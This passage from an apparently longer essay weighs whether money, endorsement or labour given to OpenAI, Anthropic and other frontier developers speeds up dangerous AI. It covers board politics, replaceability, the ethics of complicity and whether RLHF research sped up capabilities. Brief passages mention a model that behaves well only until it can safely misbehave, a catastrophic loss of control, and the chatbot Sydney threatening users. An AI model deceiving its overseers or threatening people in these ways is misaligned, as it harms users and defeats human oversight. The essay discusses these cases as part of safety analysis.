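In 2017 the blogger Ben Hoffman argued that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a valuable endorsement, as well as money, in return for a seat on its board. OpenAI had $1 billion in pledges, so he saw little reason for it to give up a seat for 3% of that sum alone. In his view, Open Philanthropy vouched for OpenAI as a safety project by becoming a material supporter. The size of the grant strengthened the endorsement, since by his count it exceeded all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had given $500,000, a sixtieth as much, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute).

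Part of that difference arose because the institute mainly did mathematical research, which costs less than competing with large companies to hire machine learning researchers. Open Philanthropy also doubted that the institute's research would reduce risk by much.

The main reply to Hoffman was that OpenAI did not need the money. Defenders of the grant recall that Altman offered a board seat casually and say he would have carried on without Open Philanthropy. They also note that major backers of young organisations often join the board. If they are right, the grant had almost no effect on OpenAI's speed, and Open Philanthropy gained a voice there very cheaply.

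This reply answers the claim that the donation sped up AI development, but it supports Hoffman's argument about endorsement. The less OpenAI needed the money, the more likely it is that it wanted the donor's endorsement. It may also simply have wanted Karnofsky's advice. Since OpenAI was short of cash by 2018, the money may have mattered more to the deal than either side assumed.

If the grant's main downside was that it endorsed OpenAI, the endorsement probably mattered most by influencing where people chose to work. One defender of the grant guessed that staff who joined OpenAI out of concern about AI risk brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years, far more than $30 million could have done. He thought that the grant was responsible for only a few of these hires, and that having such people inside was probably good overall. But even a small share of such a large effect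 matters. If these staff brought advanced AI forward by one year and the grant accounted for a twentieth of that, the grant left about 18 fewer days to prepare.

### What the board seat could control

Karnofsky's defenders say he kept safety and governance on the board's agenda and persuaded other leaders to spend time on them. Outsiders can't tell what the board would have done without him. Alignment research at OpenAI grew under Christiano during these years, but he was already working there when Open Philanthropy announced the grant.

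OpenAI's largest decision of this period was to create a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 that could take investment. Microsoft soon put in $1 billion, more than 30 times the grant. Donations became irrelevant to OpenAI's budget and, by TechStory's figures, came to $3,066 in 2021. The nonprofit's board still controlled the subsidiary, which gave each board seat more formal power. But OpenAI now depended on investors and customers, and later on staff who expected to sell their shares.

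Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year.

On 17 November 2023, Toner, Sutskever and two other directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. The board had the legal right to do this. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Many of the staff were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and Toner, Sutskever and a third director who had voted to remove him lost their seats. In court in 2026, former directors described the decision to remove him,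 as SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* recounts.

Critics of the grant overstate their case when they take this as proof that the influence was never real. A board without power could not have removed Altman, and for several days it was unclear whether he would return. Another view is that buying the seat was reasonable and the mistake came later, when safety-minded directors failed to protect their position. Their share of the board fell from about half at the start of 2023 to none a year later. In either case, the crisis showed a limit on any such seat. The directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not stop the staff from leaving with him, and OpenAI was worth little without its staff.

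### Restructuring and the lawsuit

After the crisis, OpenAI explored structures that would have weakened or ended the nonprofit's control. More than 60 organisations joined a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI to defend the charity's assets, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. When OpenAI was valued at $157 billion, Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that experts could not say whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, inferred from a tax filing that it was probably entitled to at most half of future profits. On that basis, its share would have been worth at most $78.5 billion.

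OpenAI eventually kept the nonprofit in charge. In October 2025 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation under its control, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation received shares worth about $130 billion. This was well above Chan Loui's ceiling in dollars, but it was only about 26% of the company, which had grown to be worth about $500 billion.

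Gifts of $137 million had therefore helped to create a charity with assets worth nearly a thousand times as much. The donors have no claim on those assets. If the Foundation's stake had been shared among them in proportion to cash given, Open Philanthropy would have received about $28 billion for its $30 million. If the Foundation spends some of its wealth on AI safety, as it may, early donors can take a little of the credit. But that wealth depends on the success of the company the Foundation is supposed to restrain, and Bret Taylor chairs both boards.

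Musk gave OpenAI $38 million. In early 2018 he proposed taking control of it, through a majority stake or a merger with Tesla, but the other founders refused, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). In 2024 he sued, alleging that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a charity. He asked the court to award $150 billion in damages, remove Altman and undo the 2025 restructuring, as Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports.

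On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors had testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit, and that one of them thought it had greatly enriched the nonprofit.

The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found the claims too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. Musk announced an appeal and asked for a separate final judgment so that he could begin it. By Mondaq's account, which follows the case into August 2026, the court had not granted this and he had not filed notice of an appeal. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims remained open, and the judge had appointed a mediator to try to settle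 the whole dispute, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*.

For donors who rely on a founder's stated mission, the deadline to sue may pass before they realise they have reason to. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal. He said he grasped the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, but the jury found that any harm to him came before cut-off dates in 2021 and 2022, too early for a suit filed in 2024. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, had more success than any donor. They reviewed the restructuring for a year and obtained commitments on how the Foundation would govern the company.

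### Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded a safety nonprofit and worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI had set up in 2024 after two of its most senior safety researchers left. Fortune (2024) noted that Altman was one of the committee's first members, which cast doubt on its independence. Zico Kolter, an outside academic, now chairs the committee, which has final authority over the release of new models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026).

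His formal powers are limited. The OpenAI Foundation says he will be a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also remains a government adviser, and in that role he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) tried not to lend the company his reputation. He wrote that joining neither endorsed nor criticised its safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. He estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control, the risk that worried him most, at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable. OpenAI may still gain credibility from his joining, but Hoffman's objection applies less strongly to a director who publishes that assessment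 when he joins.

Counting this seat as a return on the 2017 grant would be generous. Christiano was one of the advisers Open Philanthropy named in its disclosure, but he joined the board nine years after the grant, and his own work is enough to explain why OpenAI would want him. He also reached the board without giving OpenAI any money.

### Anthropic's first investors

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted to give safety more weight. Besides Tallinn, the investors in the first round of $124 million included Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Open Philanthropy, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million. About $500 million of that came from FTX and Alameda Research, the cryptocurrency businesses of Sam Bankman-Fried,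 who was then also one of the largest donors to AI risk work.

In 2023 Tallinn said it was good to have a safety-focused company, but that Anthropic was also a case of proliferation because it added another organisation able to build frontier models. That March he signed an open letter calling for all labs to pause training the most powerful systems for six months, including Anthropic, in which he had invested. The racing model in the previous section supports his concern, since an extra competitor usually raises the risk when everyone knows how close the others are. Anthropic's defenders answer that it improves how other labs behave, but whether it does depends on its later conduct.

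Anthropic could probably have raised its first round from ordinary venture funds, though perhaps on terms that gave the founders less control. Dario Amodei had led research at OpenAI, and several colleagues had built GPT-3, the most capable language model of its day. The FTX money would have been harder to replace. It came seven months before ChatGPT, when few investors would put $500 million into a company with no product, and it made up most of what Anthropic had raised. Without it, Anthropic might have trained large models more slowly until Google and Amazon invested in 2023.

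An investment can affect an AI company very differently from a gift. If a funding round has more buyers than shares, an investor worried about AI safety who puts in $10 million just takes another buyer's place. The company raises the same amount, so its speed barely changes. If the round has too few buyers, the same $10 million speeds the company up as much as a donation would. The investor may later be able to sell the shares to fund safety work, which a donor to the company cannot do.

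But an investor's aims do not bind later owners of the shares. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its administrators sold the Anthropic stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. None of the $800 million profit went to AI safety. The largest buyer in the first sale was a fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. The shares carried no voting rights, so neither Bankman-Fried nor the buyers gained formal control.

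## If someone else would do the work anyway, does one person's support matter?

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the work or supplied the money anyway. If it is high, one person's counterfactual effect is small, whether the work helps or harms. A new employee at a frontier developer may take a place that someone else would have filled, as may an investor in a crowded funding round. So many people apply to these developers that turning down an offer seems only to make room for the next applicant.

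### Who takes the job instead

80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Without that surgeon, another would probably have saved many of the same patients. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. The next candidate would have saved nine, so the worker adds only one. Similarly, an AI developer whose first-choice candidate turns down a job loses only the difference between what that person and the next candidate would have contributed.

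This calculation leaves out what the next candidate does instead. Benjamin Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called it the "Simple Analysis" and criticised it for omitting a chain of replacements, in which the displaced candidate takes another job, displaces someone else there, and so on.

What displaced candidates do next can matter more than how much better the person hired is at the original job. Suppose a newcomer to the field joins a safety nonprofit and does 10 units of useful work a year, where the next candidate would have done 9. If that candidate does 7 units in another safety job that would otherwise have stayed vacant, the newcomer has added 10 − 9 + 7 = 8 units. If the candidate instead joins a developer and does 3 units of harm, the newcomer's net effect is 10 − 9 − 3 = −2 units. *Replaceability with differing priorities* makes the general point that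 someone who takes a job another person could have done about as well may mostly be helping that person to pursue different aims.

At a frontier developer, replaceability reduces a new hire's effect on the employer more than their effect on the field. An engineer who joins OpenAI may barely speed it up, but the person OpenAI would otherwise have hired can now go to Google DeepMind, where they may displace another candidate. The field gains a worker if this chain ends with someone filling a post that would have stayed vacant, but not if it ends with someone leaving AI for other work. A newcomer can therefore add almost a full worker to AI development even if someone else would have taken the job.

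### Why 80,000 Hours thinks the argument is weak

80,000 Hours used replaceability in its early career advice but later came to think that people relied on it too much. An employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary and leave the post vacant. The person who gets the offer is also likely to be better than the next candidate, and employers often say the difference is large. Someone whose work is very harmful still adds a lot of harm even if half of that work would have happened anyway.

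In its guide to frontier companies, 80,000 Hours adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest these companies are short of talent. If so, another good applicant means more work gets done. Hiring is imperfect, but an offer is still evidence that the person will do the job better than the runner-up. If the job is harmful, being better at it makes taking it worse. 80,000 Hours also considers replaceability too hard to model to be an important factor in most decisions.

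The evidence from salaries is weaker for some jobs than others. High pay may reflect competition for a few exceptional researchers, while hundreds of people could do an ordinary sales or personnel job almost equally well. Anthropic's rapid hiring may mean either that suitable people are plentiful or that the company hires every suitable person it can find.

80,000 Hours apologised in 2015 for sometimes presenting replaceability in a misleadingly simple way. It had used the idea as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs, and it feared that it had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. It suggested, among other things, asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you.

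### One worker's effect on the pace of AI

Suppose, as a rough model, that the rate of progress is proportional to the number of workers raised to the power 0.3. Doubling the workforce would then raise the rate by only 23%, because the newcomers compete for the same compute and sometimes duplicate each other's work. If 10,000 people do the work, one more average worker raises the rate by 0.3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.003%. If dangerous capabilities are five years away, the extra worker brings them forward by about 1.3 hours.

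The next table varies the inputs, all of which are illustrative. Skill is relative to an average worker's, and the third column shows how much of the person's work nobody else would have done.

| Worker | Skill | Not replaced | Headcount | Time lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 100% | 10,000 | 1.3 hours |
| Average, easily replaced | 1 | 10% | 10,000 | 8 minutes |
| Very productive | 10 | 50% | 10,000 | 6.6 hours |
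| Exceptional | 100 | 50% | 10,000 | 2.7 days |
| Average, smaller field | 1 | 100% | 3,000 | 4.4 hours |
| Average, larger field | 1 | 100% | 50,000 | 16 minutes |

Real figures exist only for headcount. Anthropic's 5,300 employees and the 8,000 that OpenAI reportedly planned to have by the end of 2026 total 13,300, which reduces the average worker's effect to just under an hour. Adding Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developers would reduce it further, as would growth. If the workforce started at 13,300 and doubled every year, the same person would bring capabilities forward by about 23 minutes over five years, with about half of that coming from the first year's work. Joining a field while it is small therefore has much more effect than joining after it has grown.

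The power of 0.3 and the five years remain guesses. The formula also treats everyone's work as interchangeable, but a person who helps train larger models probably speeds things up more than one who builds applications. Two of the 11 experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* think individual effects are often small. One notes that some capabilities research closely resembles work that others are doing anyway. The other expects the incentives for capabilities research to far outweigh the boost from the people 80,000 Hours advises.

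The same formula gives a larger result for safety research because fewer people do it. In a field a tenth of the size, with 1,000 people, one average worker raises the rate of progress by 0.03%. Over five years, that adds as much safety progress as the whole field would otherwise make in 13 hours.

These two results can be compared because when dangerous capabilities arrive 1.3 hours sooner, the safety field loses 1.3 hours of work. On these assumptions, one additional safety researcher makes up for ten additional capabilities workers, as long as the safety research doesn't itself speed up capabilities. This overstates how much the safety researcher makes up for, because an earlier arrival also leaves legislators and the public less time to prepare, and extra research can't replace that time.

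### When AI does much of the research

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday could change these estimates in either direction. At that ratio, agents in a field of 10,000 people would do the work of another 31,000. If the supply of agents depends only on how much compute a company has, one more person adds one worker to the equivalent of 41,000, and the effect on capabilities falls from 1.3 hours to about 19 minutes.

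If each new employee instead directs 3.1 agents that would otherwise have stood idle, the person's share of the total doesn't change and the effect remains 1.3 hours. If people become the bottleneck because agents produce results faster than anyone can check or choose between them, human labour matters more. Raising the power from 0.3 to 0.6 to represent this gives 2.6 hours.

Whether AI agents make someone easier or harder to replace probably depends on the job. An engineer doing routine work that agents can also do is becoming easier to replace, while a researcher who decides what the agents should study, or notices that their results are wrong, may be becoming harder to replace. This applies to safety research too, but safety nonprofits have far less compute than developers, so a new employee there may have fewer agents to direct.

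Faster progress also gives each person less time to contribute. If dangerous capabilities are two years away instead of five, the average worker in the first row of the table brings them forward by about half an hour. But each lost hour may do more harm because dangerous systems are closer.

### One million dollars

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend $725 billion in 2026 on data centres and other capital projects (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). That is about $1 million every 43 seconds.

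Suppose progress also grows with spending to the power 0.3. An extra $1 million then brings capabilities forward by about 13 seconds. Some of the $725 billion has little to do with frontier AI, but even if only a tenth of it counts, the result is about two minutes. Donors can therefore mostly ignore the direct effect of an ordinary donation to a frontier developer today. The endorsement could have a larger effect, as Hoffman argued about the OpenAI grant.

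The same sum has a much larger effect when it goes to safety nonprofits. If philanthropists spend $500 million a year on AI safety, which is within the range their public statements suggest, another $1 million raises that by 0.2%. With the same exponent of 0.3, it adds 5.3 hours of safety progress. The gift is 1,450 times larger as a share of safety philanthropy than as a share of the four companies' capital spending.

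Money can be replaceable too, but MacAskill argues that a donor is usually harder to replace than an employee. If a generous person turns down a well-paid job, whoever takes it instead will probably give away very little of the salary.

### A bean from every plate

An hour over five years looks too small to matter. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined this kind of reasoning in a paper called "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In his best-known example, 100 bandits raid a village where each person has a plate of 100 baked beans. On the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's lunch. On the second, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers again go hungry, but none of them can notice the loss caused by any single bandit. The bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

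Glover thought the bandits were wrong. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains that the example convinced him of a "Principle of Divisibility": when people together cause a measurable harm, each is responsible for a fraction of it, even if nobody could notice that fraction. Each bandit's fraction is 100 beans, or one stolen lunch.

This reasoning applies to small changes in the risk of a catastrophe. In the invented case at the start, a lost month added 300 units of risk, each a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. At that rate, losing 1.3 hours adds about half a unit, or about four expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. Someone who thinks a lost month adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe would expect about 1,400 deaths. These are averages over very unlikely outcomes, but few people would call a job that caused four deaths harmless.

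Kagan (2011) describes cases where an act has bad results if enough people do it, but no single person seems to make a difference. Hiring may work like this. Suppose a developer opens a new research team for every 20 suitable applicants. Then only the applicant who completes a group of 20 makes a difference, by adding a whole team. An applicant who doesn't know whether they will complete a group has a 1 in 20 chance of adding 20 people, so on average they add one.

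Glover's principle answers the claim that one person's share is too small to matter, but not the claim that someone else would do the same thing. Glover thought most people would be reluctant to take the second claim seriously, but that anyone who judges decisions mainly by their consequences would find it very hard to refute.

### George's job offer

Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, imagines someone in this position. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, and the strain is harming his wife and small children. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that does research into chemical warfare. George says he opposes such research. The older man replies that George's refusal won't make the job or the laboratory go away, and that a keener man will take the job and push the research further.

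A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, would tell George to accept, because his family gains and the research goes more slowly. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Williams argues that this answer is wrong because it ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. George has built part of his life around opposing such weapons. If he must give that up whenever someone else's plans make it useful to do so, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity.

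A utilitarian might reply that George should refuse the job because he would feel so bad about it. Williams rejects this reply because, if accepting is best, a utilitarian has to regard George's distress as a mistake and can't give it much weight.

Williams doesn't think personal conviction always outweighs the consequences. In another of his examples, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to free the rest if a visitor called Jim kills one of them. Williams thinks Jim should probably do it. The captives are in front of him, begging him to accept, and his refusal would lead directly to twenty deaths.

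A person who fears advanced AI and considers a capabilities job is usually closer to George than to Jim, because the benefit of displacing a more reckless engineer is small and uncertain, and nobody at risk has asked for it. But Williams's argument depends on the person's existing commitments, so it is less useful to an applicant who has no settled view of AI companies, or to one who wants to work on safety there and sees that work as part of their commitment.

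### MacAskill's defence

MacAskill argues that taking a controversial job can be justified if someone else would do it anyway. In his main example, a graduate could work for a petrochemical company and donate much of her salary. Carbon dioxide harms everyone slightly, whoever emits it, so her choice does harm only if it raises total emissions. If she turns the job down, someone else will do it and emit at least as much. Taking it therefore leaves nobody worse off and helps the people who receive her donations.

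Taking some jobs changes who is harmed as well as how much harm is done. A wheat speculator, for example, may harm different people than another trader would have. MacAskill thinks taking such a job can still be right if the harm is an unintended side effect and the good is much greater. He rules out careers he calls reprehensible, such as contract killing, however much the person would donate.

AI risk resembles carbon dioxide in that a catastrophe would threaten everyone, regardless of who did the work. But MacAskill's argument requires Sophie to do no more harm than her replacement would. He sees no reason why a charitable engineer would cause more emissions than an ordinary one. In capabilities research, however, the harm comes from doing the job well, and the strongest candidate speeds up progress more than the runner-up would have.

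Donations might still make up for this. Suppose an average employee of a developer gives $1 million to safety nonprofits over five years. By the earlier estimates, the job brings dangerous capabilities forward by 1.3 hours, and the gift adds 5.3 hours of safety progress. The benefit is then about four times the harm, but only if the employee gives the money and the nonprofits use it well.

MacAskill also answers Williams. He accepts that George may have reason to refuse, but thinks that many young people have no deep commitment against the jobs open to them, and that others may misunderstand their own commitments. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but used the income to support Karl Marx, which MacAskill thinks showed more integrity than refusing would have.

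His other historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler also deliberately ran the factories inefficiently, so the example supports people who can reduce the harm from inside an organisation. It offers little support to an engineer who means to do a harmful job as well as possible.

### Complicity

Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong by taking part in it. On many moral views, it doesn't matter whether the wrong would have happened anyway. 80,000 Hours gives the example that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it would still be wrong for a bystander to shoot the victim first.

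MacAskill later co-wrote a more cautious guide, 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*. It advises against any career that directly causes significant harm, even when the benefits seem greater, partly because a harmful job can damage a person's character and reputation. Taking one makes such jobs more acceptable to other people, who may not donate anything. People also tend to overestimate the good they will do, especially when they profit from the decision.

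The other reason is moral uncertainty. The guide cites a survey of 931 professional philosophers in which only 24% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only consequences matter. Anyone who gives the other views some weight has a reason to avoid harmful work, even if they find those views less convincing.

The guide doesn't treat this as an absolute rule. It suggests that benefits of two to five times the harm may be enough when the harm is a side effect. When an act would break a basic moral rule, it estimates that many people would require benefits of about 100 times the harm. The donating employee's ratio of four to one falls within the lower range but well short of 100. Under the guide, it also matters whether the people at risk have consented, and most of the world's population has never agreed to bear the risks of advanced AI.

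Joe Carlsmith addresses this objection in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he explains why he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its models. He joined even though he believes that the technology has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, but he doesn't think his decision depends on that.

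Carlsmith distinguishes an employee's effect from the employer's. His first guess is that a new employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so joining a harmful organisation does harm. But a particular job can have the opposite effect, and he believes some safety researchers are right to work at companies he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful.

This is a good answer for someone whose job mainly reduces risk. It is much weaker for someone who builds more capable models and hopes to be a good influence on colleagues, because the complicity objection applies to the main effect of that job. Carlsmith also lists things that could bias his judgement, including his salary, any shares he holds and the views of the people around him.

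### When many people decide alike

People who each correctly calculate the effect of refusing a job can still underestimate their combined effect. Suppose fifty equally good people have offers from an AI developer. The first person on the waiting list would do 99% as much work as any of them, the second 98%, and so on down to 50% for the fiftieth. Each of the fifty with offers reasons that refusing would reduce the company's output by only 1% of one worker's output. These estimates add up to half a worker's output. But if all fifty refuse, the company has to hire the whole waiting list and loses the output of almost 13 workers.

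The mistake comes from each person assuming that the other forty-nine will accept. If they have all read the same advice and share the same values, they will probably make the same choice. Each should therefore compare what happens if all fifty accept with what happens if all fifty refuse.

Joint decisions can also have a visible effect when one person's decision doesn't. If 1,000 of the 10,000 workers in the earlier example stayed away and nobody replaced them, dangerous capabilities would arrive about 59 days later. That is close to 1,000 times the effect of one person staying away, so considering people as a group adds little when nobody replaces them. It matters most when each person's effect looks close to zero because someone else would take their place.

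One defender of the OpenAI grant guessed that employees worried about AI risk had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. Under the same formula, saving even six months out of five years would mean they had supplied about 27% of the field's effective labour. That seems too high for today's workforce, but more plausible for a small early field where a few exceptional people did much of the important work.

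Part of this joint effect comes from people influencing one another. A well-known researcher who refuses a job or resigns in protest may persuade others to do the same. An organisation that advises thousands of people should count the combined effect of everyone who follows its advice. One expert in *Anonymous advice* warns that working on capabilities undermines the cultural effect there would be if all conscientious people refused to do it.

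A more controversial view is that people should take each other's choices into account even when neither influences the other. If two strangers reason in the same way, each one's decision is evidence of what the other will do. Under some decision theories, they should choose as though they were setting a policy for everyone who reasons like them. Carlsmith takes this idea seriously, but he points out that it doesn't extend to people who would carry on regardless. He therefore argues that Anthropic need not shut down on its own, since some of its rivals would continue to race whatever it did.

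The same limit applies to job applicants. A worried engineer can count the others who share that worry and would act on it, but not the many applicants who see no danger. The fifty refusals in the example leave the company with 13 fewer workers rather than 50, because people on the waiting list still accept jobs.

The combined effect of many people's choices can also be a reason not to refuse. If everyone who fears a catastrophe avoided frontier developers entirely, the companies would lose many of their safety researchers along with some capabilities staff. Refusing only capabilities jobs would avoid the loss of safety researchers. But if all the worried people who want to do safety research choose the same company, other developers, nonprofits and governments go without them. Carlsmith considers this a real concern about Anthropic and accepts that he added to it by joining.

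## Does safety research also speed up AI capabilities?

The estimate that one extra safety researcher makes up for ten extra capabilities workers is based on the assumption that safety research doesn't speed up capabilities, but sometimes it does. This side effect is called a spillover, as is a safety advance that comes from capabilities research. In the four-part accounting, a spillover from safety research adds to T, the risk from lost preparation time, and a large enough one would cancel the benefit of the research.

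### How the spillover happens

Safety research can speed up AI capabilities mainly by bringing developers more money. A model that does what its users ask is worth more to them than an equally knowledgeable model that doesn't. If safety researchers make a model easier to direct, its developer sells more, attracts more investment and can afford a larger model next time, even if the research adds nothing to what the current model knows.

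Research into how models work can also help engineers build better ones. Anthropic's researchers studied "induction heads", parts of a language model that copy patterns from earlier in a text. A group led from Stanford then used tests of this ability to find out why a rival type of model was weaker at language, and in 2022 designed an improved version called H3. The group might have found the weakness some other way, and it is unclear whether H3 advanced frontier models at all.

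*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses "alignment tax" to mean the performance a model loses when researchers align it, and warns that developers may not adopt a technique with a high tax. So the safety techniques most likely to reach products are often those that also please customers.

### How RLHF trains a model

RLHF is the main historical case. Paul Christiano and his colleagues first used it in 2017 to train simulated robots and play Atari games. Ouyang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, later applied it to GPT-3. That model had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is a different task from following instructions. With about 40 contractors, the team retrained it in three steps:

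1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several answers from the model. A second model, called the reward model, learned to give each answer a score that predicts the rankings.
3. The first model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

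The reward model turns two scores, a and b, into a prediction of which answer a person would prefer:

**Chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))**

If answer A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is 73%, and if it scores two points more, 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the contractors' choices. The reward model can then score new answers without a person reading each one, which keeps costs low.

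The result was a family of models called InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. The two training stages for this larger version together took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size.

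That conclusion is about helpfulness on the kinds of request OpenAI's customers sent. The small model didn't have more knowledge than the large one, and RLHF on its own made models slightly worse at some standard language tests, although the team recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training. But investors and customers pay for useful answers, so a gain in helpfulness can still speed up the field.

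RLHF also made the models safer in some ways. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic answers. But when asked to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3, because it was better at following instructions.

### RLHF and ChatGPT

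OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, starting from a model it had finished early that year. The main change was in the data, for which trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

By January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users, and Microsoft was building the technology into Office and Bing through a $10 billion deal with OpenAI, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). Critics of RLHF had feared this sequence, in which a safety technique makes a product popular and the product brings in money for larger models.

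It is harder to say how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF, because ChatGPT was also free and easy to use, and OpenAI introduced all of these changes together. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z that ChatGPT was fundamentally the same technology developers could already use through OpenAI's programming interface, with perhaps a small difference from RLHF, but that the public reacted totally differently.

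### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF. He had never regarded it as a full solution, and expected it to fail when people can't judge a model's actions, or when a model behaves well only until it can safely misbehave. But he thought researchers had to build the basic method before they could study those failures or persuade anyone else that they mattered. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also rely on learning from expensive human judgements.

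He argued that RLHF had added little to profits so far, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum where much of this debate took place, was baffled. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of extra investment would have.

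Christiano answered that ChatGPT's impact came more from its training as a conversational assistant and its easy access, and that the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He said people would have been surprised anyway, probably by GPT-4.

There is some evidence on whether imitation was a good substitute for RLHF. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, people preferred InstructGPT to a baseline trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time. That is a clear advantage, but it doesn't show how many customers OpenAI would have lost with imitation alone. Habryka also pointed to Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that insulted and threatened users in early 2023, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF, but this relied on an outside writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* mentioned Character.AI,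 whose chatbots impressed people and seemed to depend mostly on imitation and prompting, though it may have used RLHF too.

The two sides came closer when they estimated the size of the effect. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was 2–5% of it. Christiano accepted that figure and guessed that an increase of that size would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. Habryka thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as other AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks.

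In a later footnote, Christiano estimated how much his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had accelerated AI. He put himself among the 100 people who had accelerated it most, but not in the top ten. He guessed that his work sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over those years, or a few days in total.

The invented figures from the start were 300 units of risk added by a lost month and 2 units removed by a researcher-year of safety research. At those rates, losing four days would add about 40 units, which 20 researcher-years could offset. Losing ten weeks would add about 690 units and require 345 researcher-years to offset. RLHF could plausibly have enabled 20 extra researcher-years of useful safety research by now, but it is much less clear that it enabled 345.

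### Would someone else have invented it?

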